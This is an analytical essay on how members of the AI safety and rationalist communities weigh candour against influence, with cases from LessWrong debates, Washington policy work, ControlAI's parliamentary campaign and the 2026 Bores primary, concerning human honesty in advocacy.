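Taylor's dialogue about the puppy charity prompted another LessWrong post, on how an organisation should balance truth-seeking against its other values. In the comments, a member wrote that he had gradually come to think LessWrong should make truth-seeking its highest value. Another reader tried to summarise his change of mind, suggesting that he had favoured instrumental rationality because it seemed useful, that this had allowed his beliefs to get worse for the sake of success, and that he now thought the trade was a bad one.

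The member didn't quite accept this confession. He said his earlier self had mostly not been trying to answer the question. Probability had seemed too hard to be worth the effort, so he had settled for a few simple rules, such as remembering how common things are. He said he had never worked against the truth but had put other things first. Sometimes he had spent 20 minutes checking an essay instead of two hours, even when he had reason to suspect his reasoning was motivated.

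Davis was incredulous because he had understood the two kinds of rationality to be aspects of the same thing. But the member's essays show that the two compete in practice, because checking takes time. Cutting a check short can be sensible when an error is unlikely, but it was harder to justify here because the member already had grounds to suspect one.

He thought some effective altruists believed they had to choose between being effective and acting with integrity. He now wanted them to keep to a high standard of accuracy even in marketing, and to learn to market well within that standard.

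Davis admitted that stating a truth could in principle leave people knowing less, and that he had recently made an argument of that sort himself. But he expected most such arguments to be excuses for cowardice or self-protection. Another member felt the opposite pressure, having been put off three times in about three months by people who treated truth-seeking as sacred, even in a discussion about how often the site should notify users of downvotes.

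### Deference and incentives in recent accounts

In a discussion after the collapse of FTX, one commenter suggested that self-deception was more common in AI safety than planned deception. In the commenter's view, people question a claim less once they notice that it is useful for their cause, and they may also avoid working out how far their beliefs rest on trust in others. The person being replied to agreed that this happened a lot, but thought it was at least as common elsewhere. That person thought the community differed from others in its capacity for deliberate deception, which could be catastrophic when combined with self-deception. Neither gave figures, though the first commenter's suggestion fits what happened to the debaters who had spent 15 minutes preparing a case.

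Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI. In a contribution to *Enough about AI timelines* in April 2025, she said she thinks people are interested in timelines because they enjoy trying to get the right answer and treat it as a game. She also argued that most changes in the forecasts are useless to anyone with a strong plan, since the plan would stay the same. If that is true, those changes have no practical value to her, but she could also be badly wrong about timelines without her work giving her any reason to notice.

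Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, said that the research organisation Resolution offered him a job studying the theory of agents and then withdrew the offer. Ngo had publicly expressed controversial political opinions and had written a curriculum that covered, among other things, claims about race and IQ. According to Ngo, Geoffrey Irving of Resolution was mainly concerned that academics new to AI safety might not want to join, and said he would also have withdrawn the offer over equally controversial left-wing opinions. Ngo didn't have the impression that anyone in particular had objected.

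He concluded that Resolution would be a worse place for open-ended research than he had hoped, and that such decisions make it risky for younger and less wealthy researchers to say what they think. Some readers defended Resolution. One called the situation unfortunate, but found some of Ngo's attitudes distasteful and thought an employer was right to worry about how he would affect its staff and reputation. The case shows that someone can lose a job in AI safety over opinions they express publicly, but not that anyone changed a belief. Employers in many fields might have made the same decision.

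Ngo often wrote about how incentives skew the thinking of rationalists and effective altruists, but he said he had failed to allow for this when he accepted an offer to join Resolution. He had warned Resolution in writing that its plan to automate safety research might also speed up AI development, but he hadn't pressed the point in his interviews. He later decided that accepting the offer had been a significant mistake, because he hadn't thought carefully about how joining might do harm.

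This is plausible, since someone who wants a job has a reason not to look for objections to it. But Ngo reached the conclusion after losing the job, when he had a reason to think badly of Resolution. His earlier warning is good evidence that he had the worry all along, but it can't show whether he gave it too little weight before the offer was withdrawn or too much afterwards.

He also recalled people at OpenAI urging one another to be careful so they would keep their political capital. He thought most of them were actually afraid of angering Sam Altman, the chief executive. He presumably heard the advice himself, but the fear is his interpretation.

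### Who writes these accounts

A few accounts can't show how common the pressure is. If ten people publish complaints, the number who feel the pressure could be 200 (if one in 20 of them writes about it) or 2,000 (if one in 200 does). Writing is easier for people who don't depend on the movement for a salary, and Ngo recognised that he could speak out at less risk than many younger researchers. People who have successfully deceived themselves won't write, because they don't know there is anything to report.

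Davis and Taylor also influenced each other. In early 2019 Taylor joined Davis in trying to persuade Yudkowsky to change his position, and Davis took part in the debate that followed her dialogue. Both describe leaders as putting other goals before candour, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached that conclusion independently.

Readers often can't check Davis's evidence, because the privacy rules he followed let him publish his theories about other people's motives but not the private conversations that may have supported them. People who knew him could judge whether he was usually fair, but other readers had only the public record. That record includes Yudkowsky's own statement that he would probably have kept quiet about strong arguments on the other side, so readers can check that point themselves.

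## The dispute over candour in AI policy work

Some people who work on AI policy think governments should halt the most advanced research, but don't expect any government to do it. When they meet a legislator, they can say what they believe and risk looking like cranks, or they can ask for something more feasible, such as safety tests, and keep quiet about the rest.

Suppose an advocate thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30%. A halt to AI development would cut it to 10%, but a campaign for one has only a 2% chance of success. Tests would cut it to 28%, and a campaign for them has a 20% chance. Either campaign lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points on average, so a small change in any of these guesses would make one campaign look better than the other, and nobody knows the real figures. The calculation also leaves out how withholding her full views would affect what other people believe,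 which is what advocates mostly argue about.

### Is silence a lie?

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of lying. Many people had told them privately that progress towards AGI ought to stop, but wouldn't say so publicly because they wanted to keep their influence. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the motive. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise safeguards as their models become more capable. They said many people loudly endorsed these policies but were much quieter about wanting a halt. As a result, others kept telling Leahy and Alfour that they were in a minority.

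Leahy and Alfour's argument about strategy doesn't depend on the word "lying". Suppose 60 of 100 specialists privately favour a halt, and each would say so if she thought at least 30 others agreed. Only ten have spoken, so the other 50 keep quiet. An official who counts public statements will conclude that a halt is a fringe idea, although most specialists support it. Leahy and Alfour's remedy was for everyone who held the belief to state it publicly. But they relied on their own conversations and gave no count of how many people privately agreed with them.

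In the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that people don't normally call this lying, and that Leahy and Alfour had chosen a loaded word instead of making an argument. The commenter added that advocating a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided she doesn't misrepresent her preference elsewhere.

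That argument defends asking for less, but not hiding what one wants. The campaigner could tell a legislator that she would prefer $20 but is asking for $15. An AI policy adviser could be equally open about wanting a halt, though she would have to accept any damage to her credibility. If she leaves it out to seem more moderate than she is, she is deceiving the legislator even if everything she says is true, but if she leaves it out because the meeting lasts ten minutes, she may mislead him unintentionally.

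### Openness and working relationships in Washington

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, discussed the accusation with a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. The former employee said they had once held much the same view as Leahy and Alfour, but had become more sympathetic to people working with government. They had heard of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after that person mentioned human extinction. The idea also takes a long time to explain, so in a short meeting it is tempting to mention it briefly and move on to nearer dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The former employee believes in those dangers too, and they support the same policies.

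The former employee still thought this misled officials about which danger worried the speaker most. The tone also misled them, because someone who talks about balancing innovation and safety doesn't sound like someone who thinks everyone may die. An official might then mention catastrophic risk in a press release without taking a 10% chance of it seriously.

Habryka sympathised with people who found the idea hard to explain, but he objected to active concealment. He had heard from several effective altruists in Washington that people recruited others for important policy jobs, asked them to play down how well they knew one another, and punished those who talked openly. He also criticised Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, for answering "I don't know" when a senator asked how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might come. Habryka saw this as evasive,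 though someone with no firm estimate could honestly give the same answer.

Habryka accepted that some people, such as dissidents under a dictatorship, have good reason to hide who they are. But he thought effective altruists had lost much of their claim to secrecy when FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried had been influential in Washington, where he was pushing for a law on cryptocurrency trading that Habryka believed would have given FTX a near-monopoly. Habryka couldn't distinguish Bankman-Fried's methods from those other effective altruists were still using. He expected a reaction like McCarthyism if the public discovered a hidden network inside the government, because people who can't tell who belongs to a network may suspect everyone.

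The former employee's compromise was to answer honestly when asked about one's connections and never ask others to hide them, but not to feel obliged to volunteer them. This has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's meta-honesty, because an official who has never heard of effective altruism won't know to ask.

Both also doubted that Conjecture met its own standard. Habryka said Alfour had tried hard to get LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that public criticism made diplomacy with the company harder. The former employee had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture. If Habryka's account is right, Alfour had wanted other people to keep quiet to protect a working relationship. That doesn't refute his later accusation, but it suggests how strong the temptation is. Habryka felt a similar temptation. He wanted someone to publish a frank description of the network in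 Washington, but he had promised to keep too many secrets to write it easily himself and was afraid of making enemies.

### Whether politics needs deception

In 2025 a commenter on *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* argued that effective politics is incompatible with LessWrong's norms. Rationalists are supposed to say what is true even when saying it does more social harm than good, but the commenter thought politics requires some deception, or at least a willingness to leave out inconvenient evidence. The commenter concluded that people with political ambitions should read LessWrong but never comment under their real names. The commenter also thought rationalists couldn't easily plan a campaign there, since they would be explaining their tricks in public.

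One of the post's authors replied that deception often backfires and makes it harder to build a coalition. Most people already dislike the idea of machines smarter than they are, so campaigners don't need to trick them. The commenter answered that nobody can tell the whole truth, and everyone has to choose which part to tell and when.

That is true, but weaker than the original claim. An adviser with ten minutes has to leave out nearly everything she knows, but she can still ask whether the legislator would decide differently if he heard what she omitted. A minor technical objection to a testing law probably wouldn't change his decision, but he might decide differently if he knew she believed the law would do almost nothing to prevent the disaster she fears.

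In another LessWrong discussion, someone asked why people shouldn't sacrifice a little integrity to win power while the world is at stake, and return to it afterwards. One reply was that people who become slightly less honest also care slightly less about honesty, so they will find the next compromise easier. Another was that making AI safe is a hard problem, and people used to fooling themselves are unlikely to solve it. A third was that people give power to those they trust not to abuse it. The questioner's side answered that it matters only whether others will *catch* the abuse. A defender of integrity replied that honest people are easy to recognise, because imitating them takes constant effort. Bankman-Fried is a counterexample, since many effective altruists trusted him until FTX failed.

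In November 2025 a LessWrong member said that the AI safety community has little integrity. The member guessed that people who deal with it are more likely to be deliberately deceived than people who deal with political parties, religions, universities or ordinary start-ups. Of the nine kinds of group in the comparison, the member rated only AI companies and the US military as worse. The member thought this was because people in AI safety are unusually capable, plan carefully how to influence what others believe, and often think a good cause justifies it. The member thought politicians, by contrast, say many false things but put surprisingly little planning into them.

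Someone with ten years in the community replied that they had never seen such planning. They worked for an organisation that explains the dangers of AI to the public and policymakers. It runs many test sessions with volunteers to find out what confuses them, and changes its explanations accordingly. But the staff try to say what they believe, including their uncertainties, and hold themselves to precise honesty. This person was willing to discuss experimental results that weaken the organisation's case, but not to open with them when time was short. They also asked themselves almost every day whether a given argument against AI would have convinced them to shut down social media.

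The critic answered that the test sessions were roughly the kind of planning in question, and that most people drop the commitment to honesty. The other member objected that the critic's clearest examples, FTX and a group called Leverage, were extreme cases. The critic agreed that these hadn't been shown to be typical, so the ranking is still one person's impression.

Test sessions can help an organisation make its wording more persuasive or more accurately understood, depending on what it measures. Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the organisation asks volunteers only whether they would support a new law, it will keep the wording that wins the most support. If it also asks how likely they think the speaker considers a catastrophe, and they say 90%, it will learn that the wording misleads them.

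### ControlAI's meetings with legislators

People who favour candour often cite ControlAI, whose unsolicited emails to British legislators at first led to sixty meetings and twenty signatures. Alfour, who devised the campaign, reported in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that by February 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 150 legislators and 112 supported its campaign. He said policy experts had been wrong to warn that politicians couldn't listen to talk of extinction. The "spectre" of his title is what he considers the community's habit of finding respectable alternatives to telling people plainly about the danger.

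In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), lgonza and a co-author counted 125 signatories to ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About half of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in devolved legislatures. The two writers disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded.

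They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest. But the total of 125 includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, and counting only members of the House of Commons gives a different result.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (superintelligence) | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
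| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

By this measure ControlAI only equalled the slowest of the other three, but it had about three people working on Parliament, no political contacts and an issue most legislators had never heard of. The other campaigns began with causes that were already familiar. The Big Ask also required less of MPs, who only had to sign a parliamentary motion. ControlAI's record is therefore respectable for a campaign of its size, but these comparisons don't test candour, because the other campaigns weren't guarded versions of the same message.

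A critic who commented on Alfour's post looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. For the others, the critic found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. The critic thought such signatures were easy to get, because another motion critical of AI had collected 33 MPs' signatures that February. Alfour replied that he had meant only to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians would listen to. The figures support that, but not his further claim that ControlAI's method works better than those of organisations that avoid talking about extinction.

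The statement was also milder than one might expect from a campaign known for bluntness. It described the risk of extinction and said superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but it asked only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which it said the government had already promised. This combined frankness with a moderate request, as the campaigner does who admits to wanting $20 and asks for $15, and the campaign showed that legislators will sign such a statement.

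A fair test would randomly assign legislators to a blunt or a guarded briefing, make the same request of both groups, and record what they did over the following year. But with 80 legislators in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a difference in signing rates of about 22 percentage points or more.

ControlAI later went much further, drafting a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in the UK. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported the draft and noted that bills without government backing rarely become law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the ban, but the government declined. The milder statement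 had 93 signatories at Westminster, so support was only somewhat lower for a far more drastic request.

ControlAI had also campaigned on other subjects before this, partly to get funding. Replying to *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Habryka criticised ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes as misleading. He thought it exaggerated the problem with carefully picked statistics, and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied this, pointed to a longer report with the arguments, and complained that Habryka had never sent him his case against the campaign. They disagreed about the facts as well as about honesty, since a campaigner who sincerely thinks deepfakes are a serious threat isn't hiding anything by saying so.

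### A political bloc with its own critics

Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong with Habryka, wanted to find out whether rationalists could gain political power without damaging their thinking. In late 2025 he proposed a bloc of donors and voters in *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, and listed the ways it might go wrong. For example, it could create a regulator full of officials who do favours for one another, or give power to trusted experts who are wrong about which controls on AI would work.

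His main worry was what he called mutual reputation alliances, in which people recommend one another and avoid saying anything bad about their allies. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a candidate will keep her promises. An independent colleague would praise the candidate 90% of the time if she is reliable and 30% of the time if she isn't. If three such colleagues judge her separately and all praise her, the donor should raise the estimate to 96%. Allies might praise her 95% of the time if she is reliable and 90% of the time if she isn't. If three allies praise her, the donor should raise the estimate only to 54%, so a donor who mistakes them for independent colleagues will be far too confident.

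The donor can't easily correct for this, because the people who know a candidate best are often her allies. Those with something bad to report may also fear that she will sue them or damage their careers. They might talk privately to someone they trust if the information can't be traced back to them.

Arnold therefore wanted evaluators, or "watchdogs", to investigate candidates and warn donors about dishonesty. They would share their findings privately while a campaign was still trying to avoid attention, then publish them so that others could check their judgment. They would separate what they had observed from what they inferred. He gave most weight to politicians who had sacrificed something for a principle or passed a useful law, and much less to those who only said sensible things in private. He also suggested public prediction markets on whether candidates would keep their promises,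 which would give each evaluator a track record.

He thought the evaluators should not also rally voters and donors. Few people are good at both jobs, and rallying encourages a frame of mind that makes careful evaluation harder. The debating experiments support him, since debaters' beliefs shifted towards the side they had to argue. He also did not want the evaluators to form a single organisation, because each would then feel pressure to protect the others' reputations.

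One reader asked who would oversee the watchdogs, and argued that any system eventually depends on people sharing good values. Arnold answered that readers would check the published reports, that almost anyone could become an evaluator, and that the system only had to be good enough to justify larger donations. Another reader doubted that public promises reveal much, because politicians lose little by breaking them. Arnold agreed that the bloc would have to measure how much each kind of evidence was worth.

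He also wanted to keep LessWrong itself out of the bloc. He was happy for people to argue there that a candidate or project would do good, but he objected to posts that try to change what members can acceptably think or say. His examples included a statement of support for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a post declaring fraud unacceptable for effective altruism. Even if both positions are right, making them the forum's official positions would give members who find evidence against them a reason to keep quiet, and the bloc would lose the people most likely to notice its mistakes. LessWrong allows such posts but keeps them off the front page. Arnold was giving his own view, not stating site policy.

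### Alex Bores and the 2026 elections

Arnold had already tried his approach on a real candidate. Some years earlier he had donated to Carrick Flynn's congressional campaign, mainly because Flynn was an effective altruist. He felt uneasy about the donation and wouldn't have defended it in public. FTX's money was then attracting people who had learned to say they cared about the right causes. In 2025 he was much more confident when he gave $7,000 to Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He didn't trust Bores's supporters to have noticed if Bores had a bad character, but Bores had got the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, through the legislature, which is harder to fake than an expression of concern.

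By the following summer, much larger donors dominated the contest. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, reported that Leading the Future, a group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent $7.6 million against Bores before the Democratic primary on 23 June. The group said it supported regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting him, and an investor in Anthropic promised another $3.5 million.

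Matching what Leading the Future spent would take more than a thousand donations like Arnold's. A candidate in such a contest has more reason to worry about a company than about a few careful donors. The Anthropic money also creates a difficulty for Arnold's evaluators, because rationalists who supported Bores so that he would regulate AI companies were now on the same side as one of the largest. An evaluator who criticised Anthropic might offend the people paying for most of the advertisements, and that kind of pressure turns honest colleagues into allies who only praise. None of this shows that Bores was a bad choice, since his legislative record was the same whoever paid for his campaign.

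### Those who want more politics

Other advocates think that rationalists worry too much about contamination and do too little. In *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, Severin Seehrich and Benjamin Schmidt argued that political work could buy time for technical research. They added that even AI systems that do what their owners want could gradually take over so much of the economy and government that ordinary people lose their influence, which better alignment research wouldn't prevent.

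Some of those who agreed had already left the discussion for practical work. One commenter said that people inclined to campaign had joined groups such as PauseAI, so LessWrong was a poor place to look for them. Seehrich and Schmidt accepted a similar explanation from a friend, who thought many of the most capable people had moved into policy and no longer needed to impress other rationalists. Another member spent a lot of time teaching rationality to the public and left AI out of it because they believed this was better for both causes.

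A separate forum for policy might protect LessWrong from campaigning, but it could also leave officials without technical advice. A lawyer who took part in the discussion had attended a European meeting on the rules companies would use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. She asked the experts there about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI system's internal workings produce its answers, and most had never heard of it.

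By late 2026 some legislators were proposing measures that advocates had once been afraid to mention. In 2023 Leahy and Alfour complained that Anthropic's chief executive had portrayed a moratorium as the most extreme form of an extreme position. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three less drastic proposals in Congress that December, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

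Advocates of candour can say that these bills prove them right, and Habryka had already suggested something similar in 2023. He suspected that for about five years people in AI policy had discouraged others from talking publicly about extinction, and that governments began to pay attention only when people ignored this advice after FTX collapsed. But he also considered the possibility that nobody would have listened before ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the same month FTX collapsed, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.
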